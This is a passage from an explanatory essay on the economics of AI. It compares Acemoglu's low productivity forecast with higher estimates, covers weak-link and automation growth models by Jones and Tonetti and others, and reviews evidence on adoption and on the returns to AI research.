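This works because, in a competitive economy, people's pay equals what they could add to output in another job. The bookkeepers whom firms no longer need were earning 0.2% of GDP, so they will add about that much to output once they change jobs. Economists don't have to trace where the bookkeepers go or how the industries that hire them trade with each other. But the theorem assumes that displaced workers do find other jobs, that monopolies and taxes don't distort prices, and that the change is small.

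In a task model, the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) equals the share of tasks that AI takes over or speeds up, weighted by their value, times the average cost saving on those tasks.

### Acemoglu's inputs

Acemoglu multiplies four numbers:

- AI could do or speed up about 20% of tasks. This comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who in early 2023 rated whether a language model, or software built on one, could halve the time a task takes.
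- Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years. This comes from a study by Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision, meaning AI that interprets images.
- AI reduces labour costs on those tasks by 27%. This is the average of two experiments, one in which professionals finished writing tasks 40% faster with ChatGPT, and one in which customer-service staff with an AI assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour.
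- Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the tasks.

The first two numbers give 4.6% of tasks, and the last two give an average cost saving of about 14%. Their product is 0.66%. The April 2024 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), had an upper bound of 0.71%. The calculation gives that figure if labour's share of the cost is 0.57 instead of about 0.53.

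Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% is probably too high, because both experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn. The right way to boil an egg is well known and doesn't depend on the situation. Diagnosing a persistent cough is harder because it depends on the patient's history, and past records may not show which diagnoses were correct. Acemoglu assumes AI brings smaller savings on hard tasks like this, which lowers the total to 0.53%. The total would fall by that much if a quarter of the affected tasks were hard and AI saved only a quarter as much on them as on easy ones.

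GDP should rise by more than TFP because better technology leads to more investment. Dividing the 0.66% TFP gain by a labour share of 0.57 gives a GDP gain of about 1.2%, and Acemoglu's own estimates range from about 1% to 1.5% over the decade.

The estimate leaves out new tasks and faster research. In *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg 2026), Acemoglu says AI would help workers most by letting them do tasks they couldn't do before. But he thinks AI companies are concentrating on automation instead. He also thinks some new tasks, such as designing manipulative advertising, could raise GDP while making people worse off. He accepts that AI may help scientists make discoveries, but does not expect this to affect the economy much within ten years.

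### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use Acemoglu's formula but choose the inputs from their own reading of the evidence. They find that AI could add 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points to annual productivity growth, with a median of 0.68. Over ten years, the median adds up to about 7%, ten times Acemoglu's figure, which is at the bottom of their range.

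No single input has to be extreme to produce a tenfold difference. The higher values in this table are illustrative:

| Input | Acemoglu | Higher values |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Profitable within ten years | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of cost | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** |

Aghion and Bunel base a second estimate on history. If AI has the same effect as electricity or computers, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year. This method avoids guessing each input, but it assumes that AI belongs with the most important technologies of the past century, which is part of what Acemoglu disputes. In *Ignore the doomsayers*, they call their estimate of 0.68 points a lower bound because the formula omits AI's contribution to new ideas. But they warn that weak competition among AI companies could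 hold growth back.

Most other estimates fall between these two. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to TFP growth. Haskel and Corrado, who call the general method "task accounting", report forecasts for labour productivity growth that range from 0.12 to 3.5 points a year. Haskel has also used another method, treating AI as an innovation and projecting its effects from recent investment in software, research and data. According to MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute that hosted him, his central estimate is up to one point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe.

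Even the highest of these forecasts would leave US growth below 6% a year, far from the 30% that defines explosive growth.

### Large changes and research

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. When an activity gets much cheaper, people use more of it, and the simple formula leaves this out. The table shows how much TFP rises when an activity that accounts for 5% of output gets cheaper, for different values of σ, the elasticity of substitution between that activity and everything else.

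| | Cost falls by 20% | Cost falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Hulten's formula | 1.0% | 4.5% |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.1% | 7.2% |
| σ = 1 | 1.1% | 12% |
| σ = 2 | 1.3% | 45% |

Acemoglu's estimate is low because he expects AI to do few tasks and to save only a little on each, not because he relies on the theorem. The formula is accurate enough for a saving of 14% on 4.6% of tasks.

Better AI models would save more on labour costs. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) measures how much faster translators work with models trained on more computation, and uses the results to adjust Acemoglu's 27% saving. It assumes that better models improve other tasks as much as they improve translation. But the saving can't exceed 100%. If AI did the labour in these tasks for free and the other inputs stayed the same, the formula would give 2.4% over ten years. The result could be larger only if AI did more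 tasks or people used much more of whatever became cheaper.

Leaving out research is a more serious limitation. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but dismisses the most important channel for those effects in a single sentence. It argues that productivity growth could double merely because more fields of science came to rely on computing power.

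Hulten's formula treats research like any other activity. If research costs 3% of GDP and AI makes all of it 14% cheaper, the formula gives a gain of 0.4%. But the same budget then buys 16% more research every year, and every firm can use the resulting ideas. In the idea production function, with λ = 1, β = 3.1 and technology initially growing by 1% a year, the extra research makes technology 1.4% better after ten years than it would otherwise have been, and 5% better in the long run.

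This example supports Acemoglu's point that most of the benefit comes after ten years, but the ten-year gain is still twice his entire estimate. The example is generous, since he expects savings of that size on fewer than 5% of tasks. If AI did most research itself, as in the models of the last two sections, growth would depend on λ and β, and Hulten's theorem would be of little use. Acemoglu seems to agree that his result depends on AI staying well short of that. He told Lichtenberg that very large productivity gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", which he doubts is near.

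### How the 2023 evidence has aged

Eloundou and colleagues made their ratings when GPT-4 was new and people mostly used language models by typing a question and reading the reply. The customer-service assistant was built on an even older model. Companies now sell agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision. A rating of the same tasks today would probably give more than 20%.

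The 23% figure may be too low for language models. Svanberg and colleagues based it on what it would cost a firm to build its own vision system for a particular task. In one of their examples, a bakery could save about $14,000 a year by using cameras to check its ingredients, which is too little to pay for the system. A firm that rents a language model shares the development cost with millions of other customers, so many more tasks may be worth automating.

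The best evidence on how savings change as AI improves comes from programming. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower in early 2025. In August 2025 it began a larger experiment with newer tools, but it now considers the results unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which METR thinks biases its estimate of the speed-up downwards.

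In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% after interactive agents arrived and 180% after autonomous ones. But the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of software releases by 30%, according to a summary by MIT Sloan. App stores gained a moderate number of new apps, but people didn't spend more time using apps overall.

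If developers work the same hours, 180% more commits would mean that each commit takes 64% less labour, more than twice Acemoglu's figure of 27%. But 30% more releases would mean that each release takes only 23% less. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that people still have to do. They estimate a σ of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which fits the models in which such steps limit output. Delay may also explain part of the difference, since a program started with an autonomous agent this year may not have reached its users yet.

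The effect on all programmers is much smaller than the effect on heavy users. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) uses a classifier to detect AI-written code and estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%.

### Acemoglu's position in 2026

Acemoglu defended his forecast in an essay that several outlets reported on in October 2026. According to Inc. Russia, he expects that by the end of the decade AI will be able to do simple office and cognitive tasks that make up about 20% of work in the United States. He thinks firms will automate only a quarter of this work within ten years, because electricity and computers also spread slowly. The original paper instead based a similar fraction on the cost of vision systems. He calls the forecast "no more than a guesstimate", according to Business Today's *‘AI won’t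 take your job anytime soon’*.

Acemoglu concedes that AI models have improved faster than he and other experts expected, but says that few applications are easy for firms to adopt. In August he told Fortune (2026) that there was little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding. He also doubts that agents can replace whole jobs. In Infobae's *El Nobel de Economía, Daron Acemoglu, no cree los empleados sean reemplazados* (2026), he gives the example of an X-ray technician, who also takes medical histories, organises records, talks to other staff and switches easily between these tasks. AI that processes the images would leave most of the job to the technician.

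In July, Acemoglu joined more than 200 economists and AI researchers in signing a statement about AI's economic effects. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced the statement, which warns that AI could become radically more powerful within a decade and transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. In his comment, Acemoglu wrote about redirecting AI to benefit workers and didn't mention growth. Signing the statement doesn't contradict a low forecast, since it describes what could happen. Still, someone who takes that possibility seriously should put a wide margin of error around his 0.66% estimate.

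### Adoption and measured productivity

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI. When the question covered only the use of AI to produce goods or services, the share saying yes rose from under 4% in late 2023 to about 9% in mid-2025. The Bureau has since broadened the question, so later figures aren't comparable.

Other surveys find that more firms use AI, but that they use it little. The blog post *High hopes* describes a survey by Yotzov and colleagues (2026) of more than 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. AI was in use at 69% of their firms, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The executives thought it had raised productivity by 0.3% over three years, or 0.1% a year, which is close to Acemoglu's forecast. But they expected a further 1.4% over the next three years, which would bring the six-year gain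 to more than twice the total he forecast for ten years. Neither figure comes from measured output, and executives have a reason to be optimistic about their own investments.

National statistics do not settle the matter either. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimates that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, as The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports. He explains the timing with a "J-curve". When a major technology arrives, firms spend time and money on training and reorganisation, which lowers measured productivity at first, and the gains come later. But much of the recent growth in GDP could come from building data centres, and Brynjolfsson himself says it takes several quarters to confirm a trend. (He also co-founded a firm that helps companies adopt AI.)

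Delo's *Rast produktivnosti zaradi UI ne bo dosegla ravni računalniške revolucije* cites a productivity measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that corrects for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. Productivity grew 0.2% in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025 with this correction, compared with 1.8% without it. The effect Acemoglu predicts, 0.07% a year, would be undetectable in either series because growth ordinarily varies by far more than that from one year to the next. An effect of one percentage point a year should become visible if it lasts for several years.

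### Whether adoption sets the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's economic effects depend much more on how quickly people and organisations adopt it than on how quickly the models improve. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and the slow process of firms adopting those products and reorganising around them. A better model directly speeds up only the first. A hospital, for example, still has to find out whether an AI system makes dangerous mistakes, decide who is responsible for them and change how its staff work.

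Electricity is the usual example of a technology that spread slowly. Central power stations opened in London and New York in the early 1880s, but only about half of factories and homes had electricity in the 1920s. Factory owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work. Acemoglu makes the same comparison in his essay and thinks AI could spread even more slowly, because firms must also decide which tasks to give to people and retrain their workers.

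AI has some advantages that electricity lacked. Firms already have the computers and internet connections it needs, so they can try it without building anything. New firms can organise themselves around AI from the start and take business from those that don't. An agent that uses the same software and screens as an employee may also require less reorganisation than earlier tools did. The Census figures rose quickly enough between 2023 and 2025 that a forty-year delay looks unlikely, though they include firms that use AI only slightly. The executives' 1.5 hours of use a week suggest that most firms are still adding AI to their existing way of working, as early factories did when they replaced steam engines with electric motors.

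Slow adoption also delays the gains without reducing their eventual size. If AI could eventually do half of all tasks but firms took forty years to adopt it, Acemoglu's ten-year forecast could be right but a poor guide to the final effect. The argument from slow adoption is weakest for AI companies, because they build the tools, their staff already know how to use them, and they can use AI in their own research without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise.

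## The case that unautomated tasks hold growth back

Some economists think AI could take over many more tasks than Acemoglu forecasts, but still expect growth to rise slowly. They argue that weak links will limit what the other tasks can add. This limit depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and on how quickly machines take over the tasks that people still do.

### Baumol's cost disease

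Four musicians take as long to play a string quartet today as they did two hundred years ago. But musicians earn far more than they did then, because otherwise they would leave for industries where output per worker has risen. So the price of a concert has risen relative to the price of a shirt. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. It affects any work that people keep buying but that hardly gets more productive, such as nursing or teaching.

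When σ is below one, the cost disease also slows growth. Suppose half of all workers make goods and half provide care. Output per worker rises by 4% a year in goods and not at all in care, and σ between the two is 0.5.

| Years from start | Price of care relative to goods | Share of spending on goods | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 2.0% |
| 35 | 4 | 33% | 1.3% |
| 70 | 16 | 20% | 0.8% |
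| 105 | 61 | 11% | 0.5% |

The factories improve as quickly in the last year as in the first, but by then they employ only 11% of workers. Total output has roughly tripled, and it can never exceed four times its starting level.

Aghion, Jones and Jones apply Baumol's idea to AI in the paper where they give their conditions for a singularity. They argue that growth depends less on what people are good at than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

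### Steady growth while automation advances

In the table, people always do all the caring. Aghion and colleagues instead consider an economy in which machines keep taking over tasks from people. In this version of their model, machines never get better at a given task, so the only progress is that machines can do more tasks.

If σ is 0.5 and machines are unlimited, output can't exceed

L / (1−f)²

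where L is the number of workers and f is the automated share. When machines do half the tasks, this is the fourfold limit given earlier. When they do 75%, the limit is 16 times what the workers could make alone, and at 87.5% it is 64 times. Each halving of the human share quadruples the limit, because twice as many people work on each remaining task and there are half as many scarce tasks.

If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks every year, the human share halves every 69 years. The limit therefore quadruples in that time, which is growth of 2% a year. Investment makes the number of machines grow at the same rate. In general, if the human share shrinks at rate x, output per worker grows at x/(1−σ).

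Capital's share of income also stays constant. It rises as machines take over more tasks and falls as the tasks they already do get cheaper relative to human work, and in the long run the two effects cancel. The model therefore reproduces both Kaldor facts while automation continues indefinitely. It also offers an explanation for why US growth stayed at about 2% through a century and a half of engines, electricity and semiconductors. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may be the next such invention. He calls this view pessimistic but possible.

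By the same formula, with σ at 0.5, growth of 10% a year requires machines to take over 5% of the remaining tasks every year, and explosive growth of 30% requires 15%. If machines eventually do every task, this limit on growth disappears.

### What unlimited software would add

The case of σ at 0.5 also gives a quick way to value a sudden breakthrough in one kind of work. Take one divided by total output as a measure of scarcity. Each task contributes a part of that scarcity equal to its share of spending. If output is 100, scarcity is 0.01, and software, at about 2% of US GDP, contributes 0.0002 of it. Unlimited software would remove this contribution and leave 0.0098, so output would rise to 1/0.0098, or about 102. Unlimited output of tasks with a share s of spending therefore multiplies total output by

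1/(1−s)

Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinite software would make a country only about 2% richer. They apply the same calculation to all cognitive work, which they take to be half of labour's two-thirds share of GDP, or a third of GDP. Unlimited cognitive output would raise GDP by 50%, or by just under 20% if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, the value they prefer.

These figures hold the output of all other tasks fixed, so they leave out whatever the people who used to do the automated work would do next. If these workers and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there, the output of those tasks would also rise by a factor of 1/(1−s). With σ at 0.5, the total gain would then be about 4% for software and 125% for cognitive work. Spread over 20 years, a gain of 125% would add about four percentage points a year to growth. The extra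 growth would be huge by the standards of the past century but still far below 30% a year, and it would stop once the transition was over.

The 2% figure also covers only software's current uses. If cheap programming let firms automate their accounting or warehouses, the gain would be larger, because machines would take over weak links elsewhere.

Jones and Tonetti defend a low σ with the history of computers. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses should be spending a growing share of their income on it. The share of US business income spent on computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, which is what a σ below one predicts. These figures predate most of the recent spending on data centres. Jones illustrates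 the idea in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* with the example that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti use this framework to estimate how quickly the human share of tasks has shrunk in the United States and how much growth that produced. In their model, output requires a fixed set of tasks, and firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than people. Tilling the soil counts as one task whether a farmer does it by hand, with an ox and plough or with a satellite-guided tractor.

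If machines get cheaper gradually, a firm automates a task when a machine costs as much as the workers it replaces, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. If the machine's productivity rises by 3.6% a year and the workers' would have stayed the same, after 20 years the task costs half what it would have with workers.

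Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) therefore has two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline is people's own improvement plus everything unrelated to automation, such as better products. Official statistics contain neither the baseline nor the gap between machines and people, so Jones and Tonetti work them out for the private business sector from 1950 to 2023:

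1. Output per unit of labour, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year.
2. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. People then concentrated on fewer tasks, which with σ at 0.3 accounts for 1.7/(1−0.3), or 2.4 points of that growth.
3. The difference, about −0.1% a year, is the baseline. Apart from automation, productivity hardly changed.
4. TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital received 35% of income on average, so machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

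For the second step, Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks machines take over next use, on average, at least as much labour as the other tasks people still do. If machines took over tasks that needed little labour, automation would free fewer people, and the baseline would have to account for more of past growth. *Past Automation and Future*, Balsinde's summary of a talk the two economists gave in February 2026, links this assumption to Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that what people find hard is often easy for machines, and the reverse. Evolution made people good at walking and seeing but left them slow at arithmetic. Machines are therefore most likely to have the advantage in work that takes people a long time.

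The second step also needs data on when each task was automated, which nobody had collected. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to read the literature on each industry, then gave the job to ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. For car making, they asked it for 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that factories needed in 1950 as well as today, such as assembling engines and fitting windscreens. In a second set of instructions, they asked what fraction of each task was automated in 1957, 1967 and so on up to 2017. The automated share is the average over all tasks.

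For private business as a whole, the automated share of tasks rises from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. On this measure, people now do 19% of the tasks but receive 58% of the income. Weak links would produce this pattern, because the remaining human work would be scarce and therefore well paid.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much TFP would have grown if automation had stopped at its 1950 extent. In this scenario, machines and people improve as fast as they really did, but machines take on no new tasks. The machines' tasks become so cheap that capital's share of income falls almost to zero, when in reality it rose to 42%. Since the formula multiplies the machines' faster improvement by that share, the improvement adds almost nothing to TFP growth. The economy would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth between 1950 and 2023. This is Baumol's cost disease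 without the automation of new tasks to offset it, and it supports the claim that growth has depended far more on machines taking on new tasks than on their improvement at tasks they already did.

The result depends on the accuracy of the estimates from Deep Research. In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti call the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. In their March version, halving the automation rate that ChatGPT reports cuts the gap between machines and people from 3.6 points a year to 0.1 and raises the baseline to 1.1%, nearly all of TFP growth. Someone who asked for less detailed tasks, or judged differently what counts as automated, could plausibly get an estimate that different.

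### Two simulations of the future

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends a fixed fraction of its output on research. Because research uses the same goods and services as everything else, it becomes automated at the same rate as the rest of the economy. New ideas make machines much better and people slightly better. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti set λ to one and β to three in the idea production function, so ideas get harder to find about as quickly as they have in the economy as a whole.

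When output rises by 1%, the new ideas that follow, and the investment they bring, eventually raise output further. The strength of this loop is the size of that further rise, in percent. If it is above one, growth is hyperbolic. Jones and Tonetti run the model once assuming that machines improve as they have in private business, and once assuming that machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry. The table gives the results from the version dated 29 March 2026.

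| | Past patterns continue | Whole economy like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Remaining tasks automated each year, at first | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Strength of the loop | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Long run | about 19% a year | infinite income around 2060 |

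The long-run row shows the case where people always have some task left, though their share of tasks shrinks towards zero. If past patterns continue, income per person in 2060 would be only 13% higher than with constant 2% growth. Growth would eventually reach 19% a year because the loop is so close to full strength, but the transition would take much longer than a century.

The long-run outcome also depends on whether machines ever take over the last few tasks. If people must always do 3% of all tasks, growth ends up at 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve, and nearly all income goes to workers. If machines take over everything, growth is hyperbolic even when past patterns continue. But the two paths look the same for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth statistics which one the economy was on.

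Even the computer-industry simulation takes 40 years to reach its singularity, partly because it starts slowly. If the loop's strength minus one replaces λ−β, the earlier formula for the date of a singularity gives roughly 1/(1.06 × 0.042), or about 23 years. The hypothetical AI laboratory took only 27 months, despite a weaker loop, because it started out growing about 7% a month.

Weak links account for the rest of the delay. If machines take over 4% of the remaining human tasks each year, the human share takes 17 years to halve. Until that share is very small, better machines mostly lower the cost of tasks that are already cheap. The loop speeds up automation over the decades, but most of the growth comes when almost no human tasks are left.

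This second simulation shows what would follow from an assumption and isn't a forecast. It starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the long-run American rate, so the US economy has not been on this path.

Jones's slides from May 2026 show somewhat faster growth than before, reaching 13% in the fast simulation. He now calls that simulation "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. Bayesian Investor's critical blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) dates the 13% to 2040 and reports a σ of 0.2.

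### When automation keeps pace with AI

Davidson and colleagues reach much earlier dates by setting σ to one, which removes the weak links. In another version of their model, σ is below one, but automation can still cancel the effect of bottlenecks if it advances fast enough. When AI takes over a task, the people who did it can move to the tasks that remain, so fewer tasks need people and each one gets more workers. Weak links hold output back only if the number of AI workers grows too fast for this process to keep up.

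The steady-growth formula gives the speed required in a simple task model. If the human share shrinks at rate x, human work can support growth in output per person of x/(1−σ). Bottlenecks stop mattering when that is at least as fast as the growth in machines per person, counting AI workers as machines:

x ≥ (1−σ) × growth rate of machines per person

For output to grow in proportion to the number of machines, as if machines did every task, the share of tasks done by humans must keep shrinking. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, that share must fall by 29% each time the number of machines per person doubles. If σ is 0.3, it must fall by 38%.

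Meeting this condition would require much faster automation than in the past. If machines per person grow by 30% a year, the human share must shrink by about 15% a year with σ at 0.5, or 21% with σ at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti estimate that it has shrunk by 1.7% a year in private business and about 4% a year in the computer industry. If growth is hyperbolic, automation must also keep accelerating.

The human share might fall fast enough to cancel the drag, since the advances that make AI workers cheaper also make them more capable. In the earlier example based on Epoch AI's *GATE* model, the human share falls from 90% to zero in six steps of 15 percentage points. If the number of AI workers rises tenfold at each step and σ is 0.5, each step must cut the human share by 68% to cancel the drag. The first step, from 90% to 75%, cuts it by only 17%, and the fifth, from 30% to 15%, cuts it by half.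 Only the last step, which cuts it to zero, is large enough. Bottlenecks would therefore slow growth through the first five steps and disappear at the sixth.

If there is a long tail of tasks, each harder for machines than the one before, machines will never automate all of them. Jones and Tonetti infer such a tail from the fact that automation has slowed as it advanced. Machines took over 22% of all tasks between 1950 and 1975 but only 17% between 1975 and 2000. Their critics disagree with them mainly about whether AI will face the same tail.

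### Whether past automation is a guide

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts Jones and Tonetti's work as a way of measuring how much past growth came from automation. He doubts it should change the minds of people who expect fast growth, because an economist could have built the same model ten years ago. Nothing in the model is specific to AI, and its parameters come from decades when no machine could do most cognitive work.

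He points out that the model has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern. In reality, firms would aim research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. This is true, but expensive labour has given firms the same reason to automate hospitals and schools for decades, and the historical automation rate already includes the results of those efforts. The objection is much stronger if AI makes such research more productive than before.

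A single stock of ideas also rules out recursive self-improvement, in which AI research improves AI much faster than other research improves the rest of the economy. Jones and Tonetti use a β of three for all ideas in both simulations. Davidson and colleagues use one for software and 0.2 for hardware, so their model allows the technologies behind AI to improve faster than the rest of the economy. The computer-industry simulation makes each idea more useful to machines, but it doesn't make ideas easier to find. AI might also make ideas easier to find by helping scientists combine earlier results and choose better experiments. Coey thinks this could change both parameters of the idea production function.

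Coey also suggests adding digital workers, a form of labour that investment can multiply. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines are already perfect substitutes for people within a task, so a new kind of machine would change the result only if it were good at tasks that people now do. Finally, Coey suggests that people and AI may do bottleneck tasks together, in which case better AI would also raise human productivity. This could matter a great deal, since Jones and Tonetti relied on introspection to set the rate at which people improve, 0.5% a year. Coey concedes that proposing extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

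The Bayesian Investor post argues that AI's progress needn't slow down as the tasks left to automate get more varied. Earlier machines each did one kind of work, so every new task needed a new invention, whereas a single AI system could learn almost any task. The author expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and world growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's industry data end between 2017 and 2023, too early for recent AI to have had much effect on them.

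The post's author does not dispute Jones and Tonetti's equations, but thinks their model would produce the faster growth if it used an earlier date for general-purpose robots. The value of σ would then matter much less, because weak-link tasks would no longer be slow to improve once machines could do them. Energy might become the next limit on growth.

As evidence, the post cites METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, which has been rising exponentially. But most of those tasks involve software, and the author bases the claim that the pattern extends to physical work on a few demonstrations of robot dexterity. Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that people will probably still do for decades, including running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. It is hard to predict from progress in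 programming when robots will be able to do these tasks.

Jones answers with cases in which automation took longer than experts expected. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more, since reading scans is only part of their work. Self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years to develop since a 2005 race for driverless vehicles, even though driving is close to a single task. These cases are evidence that the last part of a job can take much longer to automate than the first. They involve systems built for one purpose, so they don't settle whether general-purpose AI will be as slow.

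Jones calls faster growth "distinctly possible". His essay in the summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* starts from the possibility that machines will do every task a person can, and he concludes in his slides that "growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" He also expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He disagrees with the optimists mostly about whether the change will take five years or thirty. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws from the essay the more cautious part of this conclusion, that any acceleration would be slow.

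Balsinde reports from the February talk that a slow acceleration may at least give people time to deal with inequality and the dangers of AI. Jones warns that the dangers may come sooner, because an economy has to strengthen nearly all of its weak links to get the full benefit of AI, while an attacker needs to break only one. By his calculation, an AI that is superhuman at programming and ordinary at everything else would add little to GDP, but somebody could still use it to hack the financial system.

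## Evidence on the returns to AI research

The growth models rely on very different values for the returns to research, λ/β. Jones and Tonetti's values imply 1/3 for all ideas, while Davidson and colleagues' values imply 1 for software and 5 for chips. Economists estimate these returns by comparing two growth rates, which is much easier for the chip industry than for AI.

### Calculating λ/β from growth rates

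In the idea production function, if research effort grows at a steady rate, technology's growth rate settles at λ/β times that rate. Past growth rates therefore give an estimate of the ratio:

λ/β = growth rate of technology / growth rate of research effort

A technology that doubles every two years grows by about 35% a year. If research effort grows by 7% a year over the same period, λ/β is five.

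Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, studied fields from agriculture to semiconductors and found that maintaining steady progress took more and more research. Later papers take a β of 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the whole economy from this work. If λ is one, doubling research effort eventually makes chips 32 times better but improves the technology of the whole economy by only 25%.

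The calculation gives only the ratio λ/β, not λ or β separately. If λ were a half instead of one, both values of β would be half as large, so the ratio and the condition for hyperbolic growth would not change. The singularity would take twice as long to arrive, however, because its date depends on λ−β, which would also be halved.

The formula also assumes steady progress, so it underestimates λ/β if progress has been speeding up and overestimates it if progress has been slowing down.

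### Measuring progress and effort in AI

Algorithmic efficiency is hard to observe, so researchers usually calculate it like TFP, as the part of AI improvement that growth in computing power doesn't explain. Suppose this year's best model performs as well as last year's methods would have with 12 times the computation. If the developer used four times as much computation as last year, efficiency tripled, but if it used only twice as much, efficiency rose sixfold. Outsiders have had little reliable data on training computation since 2024, so they are likely to misestimate efficiency gains.

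Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that range from about 3 to 10 times a year:

- Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that efficiency triples every year in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text.
- Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimate 3.5 times a year for all stages of development together.
- Ho (2026) estimates 10 times a year, also for all stages.

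Gundlach and colleagues (2025) find lower rates that depend on scale. Pretraining efficiency rose by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 a year for small ones. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, an essay by one of the paper's authors, explains that the team tested innovations from 2012 to 2023 and found that these helped more as models used more computation.

The software-only argument assumes a fixed stock of computers, so a new method that helps only in training runs too large for those computers would not improve the laboratory's AI. Automated researchers might then find many good algorithms but make little progress. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that people may have developed methods for large models because they expected more computing power every year. Researchers who knew they would get no more chips might look for different methods.

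Research effort is also hard to measure because it combines people, computing power for experiments, and AI that does research. Cunningham and colleagues average the growth rates of these inputs, weighting each by its share of research spending. The staff of leading AI companies has grown twofold to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If salaries make up a third of spending and double every year, while computing power makes up the rest and grows 3.3-fold, research effort grows about 2.8-fold a year.

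That is almost as fast as the lowest of the three listed estimates, and λ/β would be just above one. But not all employees are researchers, and nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on AI that does research.

### Estimates for software

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) survey methods for estimating idea production from data on past research effort and progress, including in software. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho and Eth and Davidson estimate that β is above zero for software, which leaves open whether λ/β exceeds one. Past data may not settle this, and Ho and Whitfill argue for experiments in their 2025 essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

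The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides unusually detailed data on effort. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Early contestants mostly borrowed known techniques, but METR (2026) considers most of the contributions since January 2025 original.

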